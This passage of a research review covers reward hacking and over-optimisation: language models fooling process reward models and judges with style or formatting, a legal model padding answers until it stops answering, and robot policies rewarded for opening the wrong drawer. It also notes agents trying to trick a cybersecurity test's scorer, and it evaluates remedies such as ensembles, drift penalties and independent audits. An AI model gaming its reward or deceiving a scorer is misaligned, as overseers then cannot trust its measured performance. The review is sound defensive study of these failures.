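where s is how often the verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, and u is the share of training steps on which attempts received different scores. The constant b was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers, which score explanations too high on average, and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. Optimistic errors probably do more damage because they reward a bad behaviour that the model can learn, while pessimistic errors mostly waste good examples. By this account, a reward model that gives full marks for the wrong drawer is more dangerous than one that sometimes misses a success.

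The researchers repeated the work with different software and a second language model. Checking only that the cited features were enough reduced the true score in all ten repeat runs, and the reduction was clear in seven. But the score fell by 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original runs, and they couldn't explain the difference. Optimistic errors again did more damage, with a ratio of 3.2 (uncertainty range 1.0 to 10.5). The direction of the effect is therefore more reliable than its size.

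### High scores without the substance

Process reward models score each step of a solution, which should make it harder to earn a high score with bad reasoning. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained small language models on competition mathematics with only these scores as the reward. The reward rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%. They attribute 43% of the increase in reward to style. Low accuracy by itself is unsurprising, because the problems were very hard for a policy with 1.5 billion parameters, but the reward did not reflect this low accuracy.

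The two families of reward model failed in different ways. The policy learned to write elaborate but faulty arguments when trained with Skywork's models, and to avoid mistakes by writing very little when trained with Qwen's. In a separate test, the researchers searched for 100 tokens that would raise the scores of faulty solutions. This raised the smaller Skywork model's score from 0.24 to 0.95 but lowered the Qwen model's from 0.66 to 0.44. The policy still learned to exploit the Qwen model during reinforcement learning, even though this search failed against it.

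An answer can't easily be both a long, faulty argument and a nearly empty one, so requiring a high score from both reward models might be safer than using either alone. The researchers didn't test this, and a third kind of bad answer could score highly on both.

*Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) tested a reward that combines several signals, none of which measures the true objective. An 8-billion-parameter language model was trained to answer yes-or-no legal questions, with rewards for citations (weight 1.0), legal jargon (0.7) and length (0.3). Accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2% as the model mostly stopped giving an answer. The share of responses with a properly stated yes or no fell from 90.0% to 10.9%, and about 66% of the roughly 35 remaining answers were right.

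Length had the smallest weight, yet it changed the most relative to its usual spread. Responses grew until they reached the 256-token limit, which often cut off the final line where the answer belonged. The experiment therefore can't show whether the model had learned to avoid answering or reached the limit before it could answer. A careful developer wouldn't use this reward alone, but the same thing could happen on a smaller scale whenever one component is much easier to raise than the others.

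### From text to agents that act

The fitted curves and these 2026 experiments are all based on language models that write text. Even Arunkumar and colleagues' model only explained decisions about agents' requests and took no actions itself.

The evidence from agents is older or less precise. The proxy reward rose for Ibarz and colleagues' Atari agents and Jiang and colleagues' robot policies, while real performance collapsed or lagged behind. This looks like over-optimisation, but neither group fitted a curve that a developer could use to decide when to stop.

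The formulas may not hold for newer agents. Gao and colleagues expected them to break down for systems that could deliberately manipulate the reward, which their own models could not do. By July 2026, OpenAI's agents were trying to trick the scorer of a cybersecurity test.

KL divergence may also be a poor measure of how much a robot's behaviour has changed. Kwa and colleagues cite work by Laidlaw and colleagues showing that a penalty on changes in an agent's actions can be ineffective, because a small change in actions can lead to very different states. Suppose that at one point in an attempt, the initial policy swings the arm too wide 10% of the time and knocks over a glass. A policy that does this every time, but is otherwise the same, has a divergence of only 2.3 from the initial policy. A limit on KL divergence that works for a chatbot could be far too loose for a robot.

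## What detects or limits exploitation of the reward model?

Before they trust a reward model, developers commonly check whether it scores successes above failures and whether the policy succeeds more often as it trains. Robometer passed both checks on the drawer task in the CriticHack experiments, which Luo and colleagues published in October 2026. But training against it raised the wrong-drawer failure rate by 10.9 percentage points and the success rate by 10.2, while training on the simulator's completion signal raised only the success rate.

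The difference isn't due to chance, since the researchers trained eight policies on each reward and every Robometer run increased wrong-drawer failures by more than any completion run did. RoboReward-8B also increased these failures, with a smaller gain in success (5.9 points). So did the training recipe that Robometer's developers recommend, which rewards progress at every step and ends the attempt once Robometer classifies the task as complete. In a separate set of drawer attempts, Robometer classified 89% of wrong-drawer failures as complete, but only 73% of real successes.

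The pattern was the same on the real arm, with 120 trials for each reward. The Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials and the completion policies in 10.0%, close to the initial 8.3%. The difference of 14.2 points has a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 25. Success rates were too similar to tell the two rewards apart, at 17.5% for Robometer and 20.0% for completion.

### Why both checks passed

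The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the initial probability of each rollout by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the penalty's coefficient. Grouping the rollouts by outcome gives

new share of outcome c = p₀(c) · M(c) / Z

where p₀(c) is the outcome's initial share, M(c) is the average of exp(r/β) over the initial rollouts with that outcome, and Z makes the shares add up to one.

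The table applies this to the drawer task with β = 0.25. The initial shares are rounded from the measured ones, and the scores are invented.

| Outcome | Initial share | Score | exp(score/0.25) | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the middle drawer | 17% | 0.60 | 11.0 | 40% |
| Opens the upper drawer instead | 14% | 0.55 | 9.0 | 27% |
| Fails in another way | 69% | 0.20 | 2.2 | 33% |

The share of wrong-drawer failures nearly doubles, even though the reward model ranks the wrong drawer below the right one. These failures replace others that score far lower. When optimisation is weak, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average score exceeds the average over all rollouts, which is 0.32 here. Robometer's real averages were similar, at 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall.

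As β falls and optimisation gets stronger, the wrong-drawer share in this example peaks at about 32% and then shrinks, because successes score slightly higher and eventually replace wrong-drawer attempts. If the wrong drawer scored 0.62, wrong-drawer attempts would replace successes instead. Luo and colleagues saw wrong-drawer failures replace successes in a more restricted experiment, where the policy could only choose among 24 fixed sequences of random noise that determined its movements. In one run, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 of 64 attempts to 54, and successes fell from 12 to 4.

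The accuracy check passed because most failures were easy to recognise. On the initial policy's attempts, a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. Against wrong-drawer failures alone, the figure was 54%, barely better than a coin toss. Those made up only 17% of the failures, and the figure for the rest was 91%:

0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 = 0.85

A reward model that scored every wrong-drawer attempt above every success would still have reached 76% if it handled the other failures equally well.

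Robometer seems to distinguish between kinds of task but not between drawers. When the researchers rescored the same videos with the instruction "pick up the cup", every average score fell to about 0.01 or 0.02. When they used "open the top drawer", Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that had opened the middle drawer.

Luo and colleagues also cite a more general result from Fluri and colleagues (2025), that a reward model with low prediction error can still lead to high regret. Regret is the amount by which a policy's true return falls short of the best achievable one. Suppose a reward model gives full marks to a kind of failure that makes up 1% of its test data, and scores everything else correctly. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error is 0.01. A policy that produces only that failure gets the maximum reward from the model but a true return of 0, so its regret is as large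 as possible. The test set weights each mistake by how often it occurs before the policy is trained, and training changes those frequencies.

### Predicting the damage before training

Developers can use the rule about average scores in a test that requires no training. They run the initial policy, label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and score every attempt with the reward model. If wrong-object failures score higher than the attempts they compete with, training will probably make them more common. Luo and colleagues needed 120 to 512 attempts for this test, few enough that a person could label them from video, compared with 5,040 for one training run.

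The difficult part is deciding which attempts a failure replaces. On the drawer task, a wrong-drawer failure can replace any other attempt, so the researchers compared it with the average of all the others. In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block and ignore a decoy cube. The initial policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy replaced stacking the target, and the researchers compared those two outcomes directly.

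The researchers made a prediction for each of three arrangements before training on Robometer's scores. When the decoy was nearly the same red as the target, Robometer gave higher scores to cubes taken from the second position, whichever cube was there. With a blue decoy, colour mattered more than position.

| Arrangement | Prediction | Decoy stacks before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Target first, near-red decoy second | More decoy stacks | 20% → 69% |
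| Near-red decoy first, target second | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| Target first, near-red or blue decoy second | No increase | 18% → 0% |

In the last two arrangements, task success also rose, to 88% and 84%. Training with the same reward model therefore worked well or ruined task performance depending on where two cubes were placed, which a general accuracy score could not have shown.

The test predicted the outcome correctly in all nine of the group's main studies, and the group made seven of those predictions before training. But the studies cover only two tasks, and the test predicts the direction of a change better than its size. Reweighting the initial drawer attempts predicted a 7.2-point rise in wrong-drawer failures under Robometer, while the actual rise was about 10 points. Training can also create behaviour that the initial policy never showed. Developers can only test for failures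 they have thought of, so one who never labels scratched drawers won't learn whether the reward model scores them highly.

### Putting the other objects back

Robometer gave high scores to attempts that opened the wrong drawer because something in the video had opened. To remove that evidence, Luo and colleagues copied the simulator's state after each simulated attempt, returned every object that the instruction didn't name to its starting position, and rendered the frames again for Robometer to score. The average score of these wrong-drawer attempts fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while successes still scored 0.61.

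Training on the re-rendered reward raised drawer success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9 (margin of 3.7). In the arrangement where training on Robometer's reward had led the robot to stack the decoy, the robot stopped stacking it and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, policies trained on the re-rendered reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials and succeeded in 18.3%, about the same as policies trained on true completion.

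Two simpler ideas failed. When the final scene was rendered a second time without moving anything back, there were still 47 to 91 decoy stacks in 128 attempts. Giving no reward whenever an unnamed object moved by more than a millimetre cut drawer successes from 88 to 25 in 512 attempts, because nearly every successful attempt nudged another drawer.

Re-rendering requires a simulator that can restore its state and a reliable list of the objects in the instruction. It also hides side effects. If the robot knocks a cup off the cabinet, the new frames show the cup back in its place, so the reward model can't penalize the fall. The method suits a reward model that confuses objects, but a separate signal would have to penalize damage.

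### Several reward models instead of one

An ensemble scores each rollout with several reward models, in the hope that their mistakes differ. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested three ways of combining the scores in 2023: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty on disagreement,

R = mean − λ · variance

Suppose five models score a bad answer that deserves 0, and λ is 0.5.

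| Scores from the five models | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 5 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the first row, only one model is faulty. Taking the mean still gives the policy some reward for that model's mistake, while the other two rules remove this reward. In the second row, all the models share the mistake, so none of the rules helps.

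The 2023 experiment trained five reward models with different random seeds on the same comparisons, a quarter of which were deliberately mislabelled. A larger "gold" model stood in for human judgement, as in the work of Gao and colleagues. With best-of-n sampling, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 75% over a single reward model. Using the ensemble's minimum score or penalising disagreement prevented any decline in the gold score, even at 12,500 answers per prompt, but using the mean score did not. Under reinforcement learning, the minimum and the disagreement penalty reduced over-optimisation, but stopping it also required a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the quality of the answers.

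Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found less hopeful results in experiments with human comparisons. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. These were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But on two of the tasks, two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different answers more than half the time when selecting the best of 16. Disagreement grew as a policy was trained against one of the reward models.

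An ensemble can make use of disagreement among reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles whose members differed in pretraining worked better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both beat single models. But every member shared some errors, which policies could still exploit. Policies trained for factual summaries wrote too little, those trained for summary quality wrote too much, and those trained for helpfulness overused stock formats. Taking the minimum of the members' scores also worked less well than taking the mean or median, so it isn't clear which rule developers should use.

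Scores learned from comparisons have no natural zero, which creates another problem for taking the minimum. One model might score every answer to a prompt 3 points lower than the others do, and the minimum would then always be that model's score. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

Later work has mostly reduced the computation that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three output heads on one shared network and got results similar to those of three full models. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes other approaches, such as averaging the parameters of several reward models into one. These methods may reduce variety, since heads on a shared network have the same pretraining.

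On the drawer task, RoboReward-8B and Robometer made the same important error, even though they come from different research groups. Both scored wrong-drawer failures higher than attempts overall. RoboReward-8B gave these failures 0.95 on average, against 0.79 for all attempts. Averaging its scores with Robometer's would give 0.78 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.56 overall, so Luo and colleagues' test would flag the combined score as it flags each model alone. A disagreement penalty would probably do little to discourage an error that both models make.

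### Retraining the reward model on the policy's new behaviour

A frozen reward model was trained on the behaviour of earlier policies, which may differ from that of the current policy. In Ibarz and colleagues' Atari experiments, fresh labels on the current policy's behaviour kept exploits from lasting. The robot methods VLAW and WoVR refit their world models for a similar reason.

Luo and colleagues trained a small success classifier for the drawer task on 384 attempts labelled by the simulator. Of these, 288 came from earlier development runs, including attempts by policies already optimised against a learned reward, so the training data included the results of exploitation. They then trained from a second initial policy, using Robometer's score multiplied by the classifier's as the reward. Success rose by 15.5 points and wrong-drawer failures didn't increase (−0.6, with a margin of 2.8).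 With Robometer alone, success rose by 8.4 points and wrong-drawer failures by 3.8.

But the classifier worked just as well without Robometer, raising success by 15.8 points, so the improvement came from the labels. This remedy requires several hundred reliable labels for each task, and a developer who can get them may not need a general-purpose reward model for that task.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tries to keep a reward model up to date as the policy changes, without new labels, using a method called R2M. The reward model reads the answer, as usual, but also the policy's hidden states, which are the numbers inside the policy network as it processes that answer. After each policy update, R2M pairs the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, treated as preferred, with the lowest-scoring one, treated as rejected, and retrains the last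 layers of the reward model on these pairs. Most of the reward model stays frozen, so retraining takes little compute.

On AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with R2M had a win rate of 38.2%, compared with 30.2% for the same reinforcement learning on a fixed reward model. Its answers were slightly shorter, so the higher win rate didn't come from longer answers. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences also rose, from 72.3% to 78.6%.

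Retraining without the hidden states was much less useful. Huang and colleagues tested a version that updated only the final scoring layer, using the reward model's original scores. It raised the same win rate slightly, to 31.8%, but lowered the win rate on a summarisation task from 75.3% to 66.9%.

R2M's labels come from the reward model itself, which limits the kinds of mistake it can correct. If Robometer labelled its own training pairs this way, an attempt on the wrong drawer would often score highest in its group, and the update would train the model to score it even higher. The policy's hidden states give the reward model more information about the policy, but not about which drawer the user wanted.

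### Limits on drift

Penalties on drift are based on the assumption that a reward model is most reliable near the behaviour it was trained on. Whether they help with a particular failure depends on how common that failure already is. The table shows Luo and colleagues' results from the second initial policy, with changes in percentage points.

| Reward and length of training | KL divergence per decision | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
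|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer, 10 rounds | 0.46 | +1.1 | +0.7 |
| Robometer, 20 rounds | 1.01 | +3.1 | +2.0 |
| Robometer, 40 rounds | 2.15 | +8.4 | +3.8 |
| Robometer × classifier, 40 rounds | 2.38 | +15.5 | −0.6 |

Stopping Robometer training early would have prevented some wrong-drawer failures but lost most of the gain in success. The policy in the last row moved slightly further from its starting point and did better on both measures. It was trained with a different reward, and a stricter limit on distance wouldn't have changed the reward.

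Drift limits have a better chance against rare behaviour, if they measure the right distance. Laidlaw and colleagues propose one in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). The usual penalty compares the probabilities of the policies' actions. Theirs compares occupancy measures, which record how much of its time a policy spends in each state taking each action. Let μ be the new policy's occupancy measure and μ₀ the initial policy's. The penalty is the chi-squared divergence

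χ² = Σ μ²/μ₀ − 1

where the sum covers every combination of state and action.

Suppose the initial policy knocks over a glass at the very start of 1% of attempts, and the new policy does so in half of them but otherwise behaves the same. Only one decision has changed. The KL divergence between the policies' actions is 1.6 for the whole attempt, or about 0.02 per decision if an attempt has 75 of them. But the glass stays broken, so the new policy spends half its time in states that used to take up 1%. Counting only whether the glass is broken, the chi-squared divergence is

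0.5²/0.01 + 0.5²/0.99 − 1 ≈ 24

If the initial policy had broken the glass in only 0.1% of attempts, this would be about 249, while the KL divergence would rise only to 2.8. The new penalty is therefore larger both for actions with lasting consequences and for actions that the initial policy rarely took.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that optimising a proxy reward with this penalty improves the true reward under their definition of reward hacking, which requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward at the outset. In their experiments, penalties on occupancy gave higher true reward than penalties on actions in every environment. The chi-squared version was also less sensitive to its coefficient than the version based on KL divergence. The occupancy penalty is harder to compute because realistic environments have too many states to list, so they trained a separate network to estimate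 it by telling the two policies' behaviour apart.

However, the guarantee covers only the average true reward, which can improve even as wrong-drawer failures increase. These failures were also common from the start. Robometer training moved the shares of the three outcomes from roughly 17%, 14% and 69% to roughly 27%, 25% and 48%, a chi-squared divergence of only about 0.21 between the outcome distributions. A penalty strong enough to prevent that shift would also prevent most useful learning. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) proves more generally that many methods based on divergence penalties still permit reward hacking in training on a fixed dataset.

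### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, don't limit how far the policy moves. They steer it away from places where the reward changes abruptly. The objective is

maximise J − γ · ‖∇J‖²

where J is the expected proxy reward and ∇J is its gradient, which measures how fast J changes as training adjusts the policy's parameters. Near a narrow peak the gradient is large, because small changes to the policy make the reward fall steeply. Near a broad peak it stays small, so the penalty favours broad peaks.

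The argument for this assumes that true quality changes gradually, so nearly identical answers deserve nearly identical rewards. If the reward model scores them very differently, at least one score must be wrong. A policy on a sharp peak in the learned reward produces many such pairs, so the reward model is probably inaccurate there. The proof covers continuous actions with Gaussian noise, but language models choose discrete words, and it's much harder to say when two answers are close.

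In practice, the method computes the gradient, shifts the parameters slightly along it, computes the gradient again and uses the difference between the two gradients. In one experiment, this raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds it took to generate the answers.

The clearest test used school-level maths problems. A language model with 1.5 billion parameters judged the answers, with access to the correct answer to each problem. Without any penalty, policies learned to fool the judge with many brackets and invented formatting tags. The table shows real accuracy for policies of two sizes.

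| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Only the smaller model's figures are averages over several runs, but the differences are large. Gradient regularisation also helped when the reward checked both the answer and its format. When trained without a penalty, the small policy concentrated on the format, which was easier, and reached 52.1% accuracy. With the gradient penalty, it reached 56.2% but followed the format slightly less well.

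Ackermann and colleagues found that periodically resetting the reference policy in the KL penalty to the current policy has a similar effect. Developers sometimes use these resets, which allow the policy to drift further. If each stage of training continues after the reward has levelled off, the gradient shrinks and the reward model becomes more accurate on the policy's answers. On a summarisation task, resets raised a small model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%. Weakening the KL penalty alone didn't match this.

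A proxy reward can also have a broad peak in the wrong place. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that gradient regularisation could then encourage reward hacking, though they know of no proxy rewards like that. Robometer may well be one. It gave high scores to wrong-drawer attempts in general, both in simulation and on real video, which suggests a broad peak rather than a narrow one. Nobody has tested gradient regularisation on that task, so this is a guess, but I would not rely on it there without first running Luo and colleagues' test.

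### Keeping one signal out of training

Each remedy so far can fail without any sign in the reward, so developers also need a measurement that isn't part of the reward. In an early example described by Eisenstein and colleagues, Bai and colleagues (2022) trained two reward models on separate halves of a set of human comparisons. They used one to supply the reward and the other only to measure the results. Both scores rose during training, but they diverged as the policy moved away from its starting point.

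A gap of this kind is a useful warning, but it probably understates the problem because both reward models started from networks with the same pretraining data. Eisenstein and colleagues found that a reward model overrates answers chosen by another model that shares its pretraining, so a second model of the same family is a weak check on the first. It is safer to check against a different kind of evidence. Luo and colleagues measured outcomes from the simulator's record of joint positions and contacts, which Robometer never received, and that record clearly showed the open upper drawer. On a real cabinet, a cheap sensor on the upper drawer could detect the same thing.

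What the audit measures matters as much as its independence. A sensor on the middle drawer would have confirmed that success was rising but missed the wrong-drawer failures.

An audit also becomes less reliable the more a developer uses it to choose between reward designs. Suppose a developer tries 20 designs, tests each resulting policy in 40 trials, and keeps the best. If every policy really succeeds 20% of the time, the measured rates will have a standard deviation of 6.3 percentage points, and the best of the 20 will typically appear to succeed about 32% of the time. With 400 trials each, the best would still appear to succeed about 24% of the time. Testing the chosen policy again in new trials would give a rate of about 20%.

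More trials reduce this effect of luck, but they don't stop a developer from optimising the audit by hand, by adjusting the reward until the audit looks good. If the audit counts only drawer openings, the developer may keep a reward whose policy slams the arm into the cabinet. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* examines this process in reinforcement learning, where experts commonly adjust a reward by hand until the agent does well on the task's real measure. The reward can end up overfitted to the conditions in which they tested it.

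Developers can slow an audit's loss of reliability by deciding in advance what they will measure and when. Luo and colleagues chose their main comparison before the first trial on the real arm, and they evaluated every policy after 40 rounds of training instead of picking the round with the best results. It also helps to hold back a second audit until the design is final, but this works only once because the result will influence the next design.

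The drawback of withholding a signal is that the policy can't learn from it. If engineers add the upper-drawer sensor to the reward, the robot can learn to leave that drawer alone, but they will need another way to detect what it has started doing instead.
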